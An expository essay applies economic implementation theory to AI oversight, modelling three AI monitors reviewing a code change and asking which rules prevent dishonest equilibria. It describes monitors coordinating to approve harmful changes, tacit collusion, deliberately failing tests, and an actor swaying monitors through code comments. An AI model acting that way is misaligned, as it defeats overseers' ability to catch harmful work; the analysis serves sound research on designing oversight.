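# Implementation theory and its limits on oversight by several AI systems

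## What it means to implement an oversight outcome

Implementation theory, a branch of economics, studies how to write rules for self-interested participants so that, when each does what suits them best, the result is the one the rule-writer wanted. This is difficult because the right result depends on facts the participants know and the rule-writer does not. For example, a town that wants a bridge only if residents value it above its cost has to ask them how much they value it, and each has a reason to understate that value if a higher answer means a higher tax. Leonid Hurwicz gave such problems a mathematical form in 1960 and 1972. In 1977 Eric Maskin gave the first general answer to when rules can prevent every bad result. The two shared the 2007 Nobel memorial prize in economics with Roger Myerson. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper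 for the prize, traces the history.

People who supervise AI systems face the same kind of problem. An AI may produce more work, or harder work, than anyone can check, so supervisors can have other AIs report on the work, argue about it or challenge it. Those AIs may have aims of their own. Supervisors can use implementation theory to work out which outcomes a set of rules would secure despite those aims, and under what assumptions.

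### Three monitors and a code change

An AI, the *actor*, submits a change to a company's software. The change is either safe or harmful. Three other AIs, the *monitors*, have read it and know which it is. The *overseer*, the person or institution that sets the rules, wants to approve safe changes and block harmful ones but cannot tell them apart.

The *state* is everything relevant that the AIs know and the overseer does not. It includes whether the change is safe and what each AI wants, such as whether the second monitor gains from every approval. The *outcome* is whether the change is approved or blocked. A *social choice function* gives the outcome the overseer wants in each state. Here f(safe) = approve and f(harmful) = block, whatever the monitors want. A *mechanism* consists of the messages each monitor can send and a rule that turns those messages into an outcome and rewards. In the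 notation of *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002), monitor i picks a message m_i from a set M_i, and a function h gives the outcome h(m_1, m_2, m_3). The overseer fixes the mechanism in advance and keeps to it. An AI's *outside stake* is whatever it gains from an outcome apart from the overseer's reward.

To predict what a set of rules will produce, the overseer also needs a theory of how the monitors will behave under them. The strictest one available is the *dominant strategy*, a strategy that is best for a monitor whatever the others do. Take a plain majority vote with no rewards. A monitor that wants safe changes approved and harmful ones blocked can never lose by voting honestly, and a monitor that wants everything approved can never lose by voting "safe". Neither has to guess how the others will vote, which is why *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*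 (Serrano, 2003) advises designers to use dominant strategies whenever they can, though often they can't. A predictable outcome can still be a bad one, since harmful changes will go through if two of the three monitors want everything approved.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a weaker requirement. It is a set of strategies, one per monitor, in which no monitor gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Honesty then only has to be each monitor's best strategy when the others are honest.

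In a game with stages, a Nash equilibrium can depend on empty threats, so theorists use *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which requires strategies to be best responses at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. Suppose the first monitor reports, and the second, which has no outside stake, may then order a test that settles whether the report was true. The test costs the second monitor one unit, and a liar pays a heavy fine. It is a Nash equilibrium for the first monitor to tell the truth and the second to plan to test every lie, since no test ever happens and neither gains by deviating. But the threat to test is empty, because if the first monitor did lie, the second would spend a unit on the test and get nothing back. Paying the second monitor two units for each lie it exposes makes the threat credible.

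### Four equilibria, one of them wanted

Now let the overseer follow the majority and pay one unit to each monitor whose report agrees with it. All three report at once.

If all three tell the truth, nobody gains by departing. A lone dissenter cannot change the outcome, and it loses its unit. The same reasoning applies, word for word, if all three say "safe" regardless of the facts. It applies to any unanimous report. A split of two against one, on the other hand, is never an equilibrium, because the odd one out picks up a unit by joining the majority and alters nothing else. So each state has exactly two equilibria (leaving aside monitors that randomise), unanimous "safe" and unanimous "harmful". Across the two kinds of change that makes four patterns:

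| What all three monitors do | A safe change is | A harmful change is |
|---|---|---|
| Report the truth | approved | blocked |
| Always say "safe" | approved | approved |
| Always say "harmful" | blocked | blocked |
| Report the opposite of the truth | blocked | approved |

Outside stakes don't affect this calculation, because no single monitor can change the outcome when the vote is unanimous. The second row can still apply to three monitors that would all prefer the harmful change to be blocked.

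Removing the payment doesn't help either, because "always safe" remains a Nash equilibrium. It is a weaker one, since a monitor that wants harmful changes blocked loses nothing by voting honestly and might change the result if another monitor does the same. With the payment, a monitor that alone votes honestly loses one unit, so a payment that seems to reward honesty also helps sustain the dishonest equilibrium.

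The argument that truth is the obvious thing to coordinate on gives the mechanism some support when the monitors have no stake in the result. Serrano makes this argument about the equilibria of implementation theory in general, and cites experimental support for the idea that participants can learn them. But if all three monitors gain from approvals, each of them earns the same unit in the second row as for honesty, plus the outside stake, and "safe" is just as easy to coordinate on as the truth. They need no secret agreement to do this, although one would make it easier.

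Economists therefore distinguish two standards. A mechanism achieves *partial implementation* if, in every state, at least one of its equilibria gives the target outcome, and *full implementation* if every equilibrium does. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) divides the full standard into existence (some equilibrium produces the target) and uniqueness (no equilibrium produces anything else). Partial implementation requires only existence. The paid majority vote achieves partial but not full implementation.

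Authors use "weak" implementation in different senses. *Market tallies* (2026) uses "weak" for the partial standard. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences uses it for the requirement that every equilibrium be optimal, even if some optimal outcomes do not arise in any equilibrium. When each state has only one right outcome, as in the code example, this second sense is equivalent to full implementation.

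Bad equilibria occur in practice as well as in theory. The Academy describes the double auction, in which a buyer and a seller each name a price and trade if the two prices are compatible. This auction has infinitely many equilibria, whose value to the traders ranges from the best attainable to zero. In uniform-price auctions of a divisible good, Robert Wilson found equilibria in which the bidders share out the good at a very low price. Each bids high prices for any quantity below its expected share, which deters the others from trying to take more than theirs. According to Paul Klemperer, whom the Academy cites, this kind of tacit collusion has troubled many real auctions, including the British electricity market.

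### The revelation principle

Mechanisms can take any form, with any number of rounds and any kind of message or payment, so searching through all of them seems impractical. The *revelation principle* narrows the search to *direct* mechanisms, which ask each participant for its private information and make honesty an equilibrium. If a mechanism produces an outcome in equilibrium, some direct mechanism can produce the same outcome.

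The idea behind the proof is short. Take any mechanism h and one of its equilibria, in which a participant with private information t_i sends the message s_i(t_i). Build a new mechanism that asks everyone for t_i, works out the messages they would have sent, and feeds those into the old rules:

h\*(t_1, …, t_n) = h(s_1(t_1), …, s_n(t_n)).

A participant that misreports t_i to the new mechanism gets the same outcome as if it had sent the wrong message in the old one. Since it had no reason to send that message, it has no reason to misreport. Myerson writes in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007) that in a rational equilibrium "nobody can gain by lying to himself".

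The revelation principle is often used to show that a target cannot be reached, because if no direct mechanism with honest reports reaches it, no mechanism does. In Myerson's example, an object is worth $0 or $80 to a seller and $100 or $20 to a buyer, all equally likely and privately known. A mediator who asks for both values and splits the difference gives them a reason to lie. The $0 seller expects a profit of $30 from honesty and $45 from claiming $80. To make honesty at least as profitable as lying, the mediator has to let some good trades fail. The best plan that treats the two sides alike still loses a worthwhile trade one time in twelve, and the principle implies that no other haggling rules that treat them alike can do better.

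The principle is much less restrictive in the code example. The monitors all know the same facts, so the overseer can ask each of them for the whole state and ignore a single dissenter. Honesty is then an equilibrium for *any* target, even a rule that approves harmful changes and blocks safe ones. When three or more AIs share the relevant knowledge, partial implementation requires almost nothing more, so the overseer learns very little from a proof of it.

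The revelation principle does not guarantee that every equilibrium of the new mechanism gives an intended outcome. Its proof reproduces one equilibrium of the original mechanism and does not rule out others. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) gives an example in which an employer's contract asks workers for their private information. The contract has the equilibrium the employer intended and also a second, in dominant strategies, whose outcomes the employer did not intend. Maskin's theorem addresses which targets can be implemented so that every equilibrium gives an intended outcome, and it requires conditions on what the participants want.

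### What changes when the participants are AIs

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, rework the theory for AI agents and prove a revelation principle for them. Some of their changes favour the overseer. A company that pays human auditors has a budget, but an overseer spends nothing extra when it raises the number a training process attaches to a report. Bergemann and colleagues therefore treat rewards as free and unlimited, and represent a ban on an action as a reward of minus infinity. By contrast, the taxes in the best-known scheme for honest reporting about public projects typically fail to add up to the cost of the project, as the Academy notes. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, notes that the overseer can also restrict an AI's tools, computing resources or deployment, whatever the AI is capable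 of.

But the overseer knows much less than an employer usually does. In the model of Bergemann and colleagues, an AI's private information includes its preferences, the actions it can take, what it believes and what it can find out. An AI can mostly pretend only to be less capable than it is, since it can fail a test on purpose but cannot pass one beyond its abilities. In this model, a "report" includes any behaviour that affects how the AI is later treated, such as its score in a safety evaluation. A monitor that answers "I cannot tell" about the code change may therefore be ignorant or may be hiding what it knows. Even unlimited rewards are of limited help if the overseer does not know what the monitor would have to give up.

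Three monitors may be instances of the same model or of closely related models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more correlated between models that shared a provider or architecture, but accurate models made similar errors even when they shared neither. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how many independent opinions an overseer has.

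This causes two problems in the code example. First, all three monitors can agree and be honestly mistaken, which violates the assumption that they know the state. Second, the Nash test holds two reports fixed while the third changes, but identical copies given identical inputs may be unable to deviate alone. If so, the relevant comparison is between all three telling the truth and all three saying "safe".

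### What it means for an AI to prefer something

All of these definitions refer to what a monitor wants. Bergemann and colleagues offer three ways to interpret an AI's preferences. Read literally, they are whatever training has reinforced. Read as a metaphor, they summarise stable choices. If a system chooses consistently, an economist can describe it *as if* it maximised some quantity, without making any claim about its inner life. On the third reading, preference is a benchmark for coherent behaviour. The idea is that strong AIs competing in markets should come close to this benchmark, because rivals could take an incoherent AI's resources through a series of trades that it accepts one by one.

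The as-if reading is the one experiments can test most directly, and the results are mixed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) starts from a mathematical identity. When a model must answer with a single token, it picks option i with probability exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j), where the u's are its raw scores for the options. This is a standard economic model of choice with utilities u, so the utilities can always be defined, but they need not be stable. The models' choices were coherent about economic content but also shifted with an option's position and with the other options on the menu.

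Context shifts models' preferences far more than rewording the question does. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million pairwise choices from five models, which were presented with the choices either while supposedly writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, or with no such task. The broad ordering of outcomes held across contexts, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in one region against lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. In a companion test on rankings of countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most context-sensitive model, with significant shifts in 33 of 60 comparisons, and a small Llama model was the least, with 15. Five models are weak evidence of a trend, but the result runs against the expectation of Bergemann and colleagues that commercial pressure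 will make AI choices steadily more coherent. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes that the choice of prompt switches individual preferences on or off.

In a footnote, Bergemann and colleagues address preferences that vary with context by reading the results as conditional on the prompt. This seems right, but only while the overseer controls the context. Each AI's preferences are already part of the state, so a monitor whose preferences vary with context only adds states in which the mechanism has to work. But if an actor could shift a monitor's preferences through comments in the code it submits, the actor would be choosing part of the state. Trhlik and colleagues did not test whether an actor could do this.

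A stable ranking may also fail to work as an incentive. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings of outcomes to seven models and could predict held-out choices with 94% accuracy. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges who did not know the promised outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8% of its comparisons. These incentives were promises in a prompt, whereas rewards in training alter the model itself, so the result is a problem for an overseer who plans to motivate deployed monitors with promises but not for the literal reading.

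### One good equilibrium, or all of them

Most recent frameworks for AI agents use the partial standard. Bergemann and colleagues say they are largely interested in whether the target is *an* equilibrium. They leave full implementation, which they expect could help deter collusion, to later work. Tian likewise treats one supporting equilibrium as enough. This is partly defensible, because an overseer that trains its monitors has some influence over which equilibrium they reach, unlike an auctioneer facing strangers. But that influence does not guarantee the intended equilibrium, and Maskin and Sjostrom cite work in which a mechanism's participants adjust gradually and reach the wrong one.

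*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It studies a user who consults several AIs with different aims, and its guarantees hold in every Nash equilibrium of the game among the AIs' designers. In the main case, if a perfectly aligned AI could lead the user to her best action, competition among misaligned AIs also leads her to it. This requires some weighted sum of the AIs' utilities, with no negative weights, to be close to the user's own utility. The paper's example is a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each biased towards one manufacturer's drugs. If every manufacturer has an AI in the market, the biases cancel in the average. In the code change example, this condition could hold if one monitor gained from approvals and another gained as much from blocks. If all three monitors gain from approvals, every such sum favours approval.

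## What simultaneous reports can achieve in Nash equilibrium

The paid majority vote has an unwanted equilibrium both when the change is safe and when it is harmful. A more sophisticated rule might remove it, but whether one exists depends on how the monitors' preferences vary with the facts.

Let an outcome now consist of the overseer's decision to approve or block and the reward to each monitor. Suppose each monitor's ranking of these outcomes is the same in two states. Under any mechanism, the monitors then play the same game in both states, because the available messages, their consequences and each monitor's ranking of those consequences are the same. The game therefore has the same equilibria in both states, so an overseer who wants approval in one and blocking in the other cannot achieve full implementation.

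The overseer needs a *preference reversal*, meaning that some monitor must rank two outcomes one way when the change is safe and the other way when it is harmful. Maskin and Sjostrom list this as a requirement on every implementable target, whatever equilibrium concept the designer uses. It excludes targets that depend on how strongly participants prefer one outcome to another, as utilitarian rules do, rather than on how they rank the outcomes.

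Suppose each monitor gains 100 units from any approval. Its payoff is 100 + r_i if the change goes through and r_i if it doesn't, where r_i is its reward. This payoff doesn't depend on the state, which here is whether the change is harmful. The overseer can outweigh the gain from approval by paying 101 units for a block, but the monitor would then want every change blocked. To pay for blocks only when the change is harmful, the overseer would have to know which changes are harmful.

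Monitors that care only about reward are no better, though they may look like ideal neutral witnesses because they have no stake in the code. Such a monitor's payoff is r_i whether the change is safe or harmful. If all three monitors are like this, any messages that lead to approval in equilibrium when the change is safe also do so when it is harmful.

Unanimous truth can still be an equilibrium in both states, but then unanimous lying is one too. One way to avoid this is to tie rewards to something that depends on the state, such as hard evidence or a later software failure. This works because a promise of one unit if nothing breaks is worth more to a monitor when the change is safe. The mechanisms below base rewards only on the reports.

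### Maskin monotonicity

For Nash equilibrium, a reversal somewhere in the rankings is not enough. It has to involve the outcome that the overseer wants to move away from. Write u_i(a, θ) for monitor i's payoff from outcome a in state θ. Take any two states θ and θ′, in either order, for which a target f picks different outcomes. The target satisfies *Maskin monotonicity* if there is always a monitor i and an outcome b with

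u_i(f(θ), θ) ≥ u_i(b, θ) and u_i(b, θ′) > u_i(f(θ), θ′).

An outcome chosen in state θ stays chosen in state θ′ unless it falls in some monitor's ranking, meaning that some monitor i likes it at least as well as another outcome b in θ but prefers b in θ′.

To see why full implementation requires this, suppose a mechanism fully implements f, and let the messages m be an equilibrium in state θ with outcome f(θ). Because m is an equilibrium, no monitor can get an outcome it prefers to f(θ) by changing only its own message. Now suppose f(θ) does not fall in any monitor's ranking when the state changes to θ′. Then no monitor can gain by changing its message in θ′ either, so m is still an equilibrium and still gives f(θ). But every equilibrium in θ′ must give f(θ′), so f(θ) = f(θ′).

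In a survey also called *Implementation Theory*, Palfrey (1995) uses the judgement of Solomon to show how a sensible target can fail this test. Two women, Ms. α and Ms. β, claim a baby. The king can give it to either of them, divide it, or put both women and the child to death. The true mother would rather see her rival get the baby than see it divided, and the false claimant would rather see it divided. Each woman's preference between these two outcomes therefore reverses depending on whether she is the mother, but this doesn't help, because her first choice is always to get the baby herself. If the mother is β instead of α, α still ranks getting the baby first, and β ranks α getting it higher than she would as the false claimant. Since giving the baby to α falls in neither woman's ranking, any messages that win α the baby in equilibrium when it is hers also win it when it isn't. Mechanisms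 with several stages can reach some targets of this kind.

Monotonicity is very restrictive when the overseer knows nothing about the participants' preferences. Suppose every strict ranking of the outcomes is possible, and the target has a single right outcome in each state and uses at least three outcomes across all states. Maskin and Sjostrom report that a mechanism can then fully implement the target only if the target is dictatorial, meaning that one participant always gets its favourite outcome. To implement any other target of this kind, the overseer has to be able to rule out some preferences in advance.

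### Maskin's mechanism

Monotonicity is necessary and nearly sufficient. With three or more participants, Maskin's theorem requires only one more condition, *no veto power*, which means that the target must choose any outcome that all participants but one rank first. The proof uses a single mechanism that works for every target meeting both conditions. Each of the n participants names a state, an outcome and a whole number from 1 to n, and the result depends on how closely their reports agree.

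- Consensus: if all of them name the same state, together with the target outcome for that state, that outcome follows.
- Lone dissent: if all but one agree in this way, the overseer looks at how the dissenter would rank outcomes in the state the others named. If the dissenter would not prefer its own proposal to the agreed outcome in that state, it gets its proposal. If it would, the agreed outcome stands.
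- Numbers game: in every other case the overseer adds up the numbers and divides by n. The remainder picks out one participant, whose proposal follows.

The mechanism depends mainly on its rule for lone dissent, which gives a dissenter only outcomes that it would have no reason to ask for if the others were telling the truth. So when the consensus is true, nobody gains by dissenting. If the consensus is false and leads to a wrong outcome, monotonicity guarantees that some participant can dissent and get an outcome it prefers, so the false consensus is not an equilibrium.

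The numbers game applies to the remaining disagreements. A participant that knows the others' numbers can always choose its own to win. A disagreement can therefore be stable only if all participants, or all but one, already have their favourite outcome. The no-veto-power condition ensures that any such outcome is the target.

### One conscientious monitor

The following application to the code change does not come from the economics literature. Two of the three monitors want every change approved. The other, the conscientious monitor, wants safe changes approved and harmful ones blocked. The monitors know which of them is conscientious, but the overseer does not. There are six states, because the change can be safe or harmful and monitor 1, 2 or 3 can be the conscientious one. For now the overseer gives no rewards, so the only outcomes are approve and block.

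| From | To | Target | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Harmful, monitor k conscientious | Approve becomes block | Monitor k now prefers a block |
| Harmful, monitor k conscientious | Safe | Block becomes approve | Monitor k now prefers approval |
| Safe | Safe, another monitor conscientious | Unchanged | None needed |
| Harmful | Harmful, another monitor conscientious | Unchanged | None needed |

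The target is monotonic even though the overseer cannot identify monitor k, because monotonicity requires only that some monitor's ranking reverse for each pair of states.

The no-veto-power condition fails, though. When the change is harmful, two of the three monitors rank approval first, so the condition requires approval, but the goal is to block. Maskin's theorem therefore does not apply. No veto power helps to guarantee success but is not necessary for it, and in this example the mechanism still works as long as the monitors do not randomise. Suppose the change is harmful and monitor 2 is conscientious. A false consensus on "safe" is not an equilibrium, because monitor 2 can dissent and propose a block, which it would not want if the change were safe. In any disagreement, monitor 2 can get a block and at least one of the others can get an approval, so some monitor always wants to change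 its message. When the change is safe, all three want approval, and a false consensus on "harmful" is not an equilibrium because the monitor named as conscientious can ask for approval.

Rewards restore the no-veto-power condition, and with it the theorem's guarantee. If the overseer divides a fixed pool of ten units among the monitors, each monitor's favourite outcome includes all ten units for itself. No two monitors then share a favourite, so the condition is satisfied automatically. Maskin and Sjostrom make the same point about economies in which people divide a stock of goods. Monotonicity still holds if the target pays the same rewards in every state, because the conscientious monitor's reversal between approving and blocking holds at equal pay. The pool must be shared because, if the overseer could pay every monitor its maximum at once, two of them could agree that approval with maximum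 pay for everyone is best, and the condition would fail again.

The conscientious monitor's preference for blocking harmful changes can be weak, because any strict preference produces the reversal. But every state must include such a monitor. If there were a seventh state in which the change is harmful and no monitor minds, all three would rank outcomes exactly as they do when the change is safe, so no mechanism could distinguish the two cases. A monitor that wants everything blocked can't replace a conscientious one, because its ranking never reverses either. The overseer therefore has to know from some other source, such as how it trained the monitors, that at least one of them is conscientious.

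### Why two monitors are harder than three

The overseer can easily pick out a lone dissenter among three monitors, but with only two, it sees only that they disagree. Suppose monitor 1 reports "safe" and monitor 2 reports "harmful". Either the change is safe and monitor 2 is lying, or it is harmful and monitor 1 is lying. The outcome of these reports must not reward either lie, so monitor 2 must not prefer it to approval when the change is safe, and monitor 1 must not prefer it to a block when the change is harmful.

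No such outcome exists if monitor 1 always wants approval and monitor 2 always wants a block, because approving rewards monitor 1 for lying about harmful changes and blocking rewards monitor 2 for lying about safe ones. Even partial implementation fails in this case. Palfrey shows that this cannot happen with three or more fully informed participants.

Fining both monitors whenever they disagree makes honesty an equilibrium again, but it also means that a truthful monitor is fined if the other lies. Equilibria in which both monitors tell the same lie remain. Full implementation still requires the target to be monotonic, but Maskin and Sjostrom find that in most economic settings, where both participants have something to lose, implementation is not much harder with two participants than with three.

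Without such a punishment the results are bleak. Maskin, and separately Hurwicz and David Schmeidler, considered two participants who may have any strict ranking of the outcomes. They proved that a mechanism can fully implement an efficient target, one that never picks an outcome when both would prefer another, only if one participant is a dictator. The argument is short:

1. For each outcome a, one of the two must be able to bring a about whatever the other does. Otherwise some messages leave both unable to reach a and stuck with another outcome x, and this is an equilibrium when both rank a first and x second.
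2. The same participant must have this power over every outcome. If one could always force a and the other could always force b, there would be no equilibrium when each wanted the outcome it could force.

*Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026), a study of two-person bargaining, calls these impossibility results "very general". It also cites Hannu Vartiainen's proof that no efficient bargaining solution that treats both sides alike is Nash implementable. A third informed monitor therefore gives an overseer much more than an extra opinion, provided it can answer independently of the other two.

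### The objection to integer games

The numbers game is the weakest part of Maskin's construction, because it is designed to have no stable solution. Many later proofs use a similar device, the *integer game*, in which the participant who names the highest whole number gets its favourite outcome. When favourites differ, somebody always has a reason to name a higher number, so the game has no equilibrium and therefore no bad one. *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022) traces the standard criticism of this device to a 1992 paper by Matthew Jackson. This is a problem with AI monitors because they will send some message even in a game without an equilibrium, and the overseer cannot use the theory to predict which one.

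Restricting the numbers to a finite range, as in the mechanism above, allows equilibria in which the monitors randomise. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that these need not give the target outcome. In the code example without rewards, one such equilibrium lets a harmful change through two times in three. Each monitor proposes its favourite decision and pairs it with a state in which that decision would be wrong, so that no single monitor can create a consensus by changing its message. Each then picks 1, 2 or 3 at random. Whatever number one monitor picks, all three monitors are equally likely to win, so none gains by doing anything else.

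Maskin devised a version of his mechanism that works even when participants randomise, but it needs unlimited integers, and finite mechanisms cannot always replace it. Jackson constructed a monotonic target, with two participants and four outcomes, for which every finite mechanism that gets the right result when participants don't randomise also has a bad equilibrium in which they do.

### Virtual implementation

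Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, avoided integer games by requiring only *virtual implementation*, meaning that the right outcome occurs with a probability as close to one as the overseer likes. They showed that with three or more participants and very weak assumptions about preferences, a finite mechanism can virtually implement any target with one right outcome per state.

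Monotonicity is no longer required because, with randomness, the overseer can use any preference reversal, even one that doesn't involve the target outcome. If a participant prefers b to c in one state and c to b in another, the overseer can let it choose between them with some tiny probability, and its choice then helps distinguish the states. Palfrey makes the argument geometrically. For a participant that maximises expected payoff, lotteries of equal value lie on parallel planes, which tilt when its preferences over lotteries change. Close to any lottery that gives every outcome some chance, there are then two lotteries that the participant now ranks in the opposite order.

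Solomon could use the women's preference reversal in this way, by giving each a small chance to choose whether the baby goes to her rival or is divided. But the false claimant would choose division, so Solomon would sometimes have to divide the baby.

Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism uses a large number of small decisions. The code example, with invented figures, illustrates a variant with fines. Two monitors gain 100 units from any approval, and the conscientious monitor gains 100 units from the right decision. All monitors submit their answers simultaneously, each stating which decision it prefers and giving 1,000 numbered reports on whether the change is safe or harmful.

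- With probability 1%, the overseer picks a monitor at random and carries out the decision it said it preferred. Misstating a preference therefore costs a monitor a third of 1% of 100 units, or 0.33 units.
- Otherwise the overseer picks one of the 1,000 numbers at random and follows the majority of the three reports with that number. Changing the result for a single number is worth at most 0.1 units to a monitor.
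- If any monitor says that it prefers a block, the overseer infers that the change is harmful. A monitor pays 0.0001 units for each report that contradicts the inferred state. It pays a further 0.2 units if no other monitor contradicted that state at an earlier number.

A monitor's fines can never exceed 0.3 units, which is less than the 0.33 units it loses by misstating its preference. It therefore does best to report its preference honestly, whatever the others do.

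If the other two monitors are honest in report 1, a lie leaves the majority unchanged and incurs a fine. If either of them lies, lying too gains a monitor at most 0.1 units and loses it 0.2 units that an honest report would have saved. So no monitor lies in report 1. Once lies in report 1 are ruled out, the same reasoning applies to report 2, and so on up to report 1,000. The only strategy left is to be honest in every report, and nobody pays a fine. A harmful change goes through only if the overseer happens to act on the stated preference of a monitor that wants everything approved, which occurs about once in 150 harmful changes.

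This argument assumes that each monitor avoids strategies that are certain to do worse than some alternative, expects the others to do the same, expects them to expect it, and so on. It does not assume that the monitors have reached an equilibrium.

Glazer and Rosenthal (1992), in *A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms*, criticised the reliance on such long chains of elimination. The figures above illustrate the concern. If the two monitors that want everything approved both report "safe" 1,000 times about a harmful change, each gains about 99 units and pays 0.3 in fines. The theory predicts that they won't, because each could save 0.2 units by starting to lie one report later than the other. The same reasoning applies to each later starting point, until neither monitor lies at all.

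Abreu and Matsushima (1992) replied in *A Response to Glazer and Rosenthal* that conventional decision theory accepts this kind of reasoning. The known paradoxes about rational players concern games in which one player can see another make an irrational move, but here everyone moves at once. That answers the logical objection, but it remains an empirical question whether particular AI monitors would follow the argument through a thousand steps with 99 units at stake, even without any agreement between them.

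The results also depend on what rewards the overseer can offer. According to *A New Necessary Condition for Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, the existing proofs assume in effect that participants value some money-like good at a constant rate, and no weaker assumption is enough in general. The requirements are stricter when all participants have identical preferences, as copies of one model might. Zhou and Ackerman found that promising models rewards made no difference to the quality of their work, which is a reason to test whether models value any such good before relying on small fines.

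### Exact results with finite rules

Chen and colleagues proved that, when the mechanism can use lotteries and payments, Maskin monotonicity is necessary and sufficient for exact, full implementation by a finite mechanism. Their theorem holds for two or more participants and covers randomised strategies.

In the mechanism of Chen and colleagues, each participant describes its own preferences and, separately, everyone's preferences. The overseer draws two participants, i and j, and compares their descriptions of everyone. If these match, the overseer chooses the target outcome for the described state unless j's description of itself gives it a reason to object. It has a reason if it would prefer another outcome to the target under the preferences it reported for itself, but not under those the common description gives it. In that case j acts as what Chen and colleagues call a "whistle-blower"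 and almost always gets the outcome it prefers. If the descriptions differ or j objects, the overseer also adds a small chance of a lottery that makes it strictly best for participants to describe themselves honestly. Participants pay fines when their descriptions of each other do not match.

The proof has three steps. First, if a participant is honest about itself, the fines make everyone else describe it correctly. Second, everyone must then describe the same state in equilibrium. Third, nobody objects to that state. If the shared description were false and led to a wrong outcome, monotonicity would give someone a reason to object, so the outcome must be right.

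The code target with one conscientious monitor is monotonic, so this theorem covers it. Suppose all three monitors described a harmful change as safe. The overseer would draw the conscientious monitor as j one time in three, and would then almost always block the change because that monitor says it prefers a block. In the other draws the overseer would approve the change. A one-in-three chance is enough to make objecting worthwhile, and the fines then make the false description unprofitable. In equilibrium no harmful change goes through and nobody pays a fine. When there are three or more participants and the target is monotonic even without payments, as it is here, the overseer can also make the fines as small as it likes. Chen and colleagues show that the result survives small errors in what participants know, but a serious misreading of the code shared by all three monitors would be a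 much larger error. This method cannot achieve targets like Solomon's.

Neither approach lets the overseer distinguish between states in which the monitors have the same preferences. Virtual implementation replaces monotonicity with what Serrano calls "a basic ordinality condition", which requires a preference reversal. If all three monitors want approval in both states, they open by stating the same preferences in both, and the overseer learns nothing from those statements.

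### A slight preference for honesty

*Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals* (Dutta and Sen, 2011) assumes that at least one participant is *partially honest*. Such a participant prefers to report the true state whenever doing so leads to an outcome at least as good for it as lying would, but it will still lie for any gain, however small. The paper proves that, with three or more participants, a mechanism can fully implement every target that satisfies no veto power. Monotonicity is no longer necessary, and the overseer doesn't have to know which participants are partially honest.

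Their mechanism resembles Maskin's but gives a lone dissenter no influence on the outcome. Each participant names a state, an outcome and a whole number. If all participants, or all but one, name the same state and the target outcome for it, the mechanism selects that outcome. Otherwise it selects the outcome named by the participant with the highest number. Suppose everyone names the same false state. No participant can change the outcome alone, so the partially honest one can switch to the truth without getting a worse outcome. It does so, which means the unanimous lie is not an equilibrium.

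This works only because telling the truth doesn't reduce a monitor's reward. In the majority vote that rewards agreement, a monitor that tells the truth when all the others lie loses a unit of reward, and a partially honest monitor would keep lying to avoid that loss. An overseer that hopes to benefit from a weak preference for honesty should not reward monitors for agreeing with one another.

Partial honesty avoids the basic limit by giving monitors preferences over their reports as well as over outcomes. Monitors that care only about reward rank outcomes the same way in both states. With the outcome held fixed, a partially honest monitor prefers to report "safe" when the change is safe and "harmful" when it is harmful. This is a preference reversal over pairs of outcomes and reports, and it occurs between any two states in which the true reports differ. Dutta and Sen note that monotonicity,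 restated for such pairs, holds automatically.

The overseer still needs the no-veto-power condition. If all three monitors want every change approved and there are no rewards, a harmful change can go through in equilibrium. This happens if two monitors name different false states, the honest one names the true state, and the monitor with the highest number proposes approval. Every monitor then gets its favourite outcome, so none wants to change its report. As before, dividing a fixed pool of rewards fixes this, because some monitor would always want to name the highest number and take the whole pool. The theorem can then cover monitors that all gain from approving harmful code, as long as one of them is partially honest. But it relies on an integer game, so Jackson's criticism applies in full.

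Dutta and Sen avoid integer games by making the stronger assumption that every participant is partially honest and that preferences meet a further condition, which ordinary exchange economies satisfy. They can then make reporting the true state a strictly dominant strategy for everyone. In a separate result, they weaken the honesty assumption, requiring only that one particular participant be partially honest with some positive probability, however small. The equilibrium concept then has to allow for participants' uncertainty about each other.

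With two participants, partial honesty removes the need for monotonicity, but when their reports disagree, the overseer must still find an outcome that rewards neither possible liar. Dutta and Sen show that this requirement rules out many targets even when both participants are partially honest. Partial honesty does allow some efficient targets without a dictator, which the older impossibility theorem excluded.

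An overseer can try to train a monitor to have a weak preference for honesty, which is much less demanding than training it to be honest whatever the consequences. How useful this preference is depends on which questions it covers. *Treading a fine line* (Lombardi and Yoshihara, 2018) examines participants who are truthful about their own preferences but only some of the preferences of others. In the code example, honesty limited to one's own preferences would be of little use if every monitor wants approval in both states. The true answer to "which decision do you prefer?" is then the same for safe and harmful changes, so the overseer needs a monitor that is also reluctant to lie about the code.

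## Sequential reports and challenges

If a target is not Maskin monotonic, any simultaneous-report mechanism that can reach it also has unwanted Nash equilibria. If the participants play a subgame-perfect equilibrium, an overseer can often remove the unwanted equilibria by adding stages, because subgame perfection rules out those that depend on empty threats.

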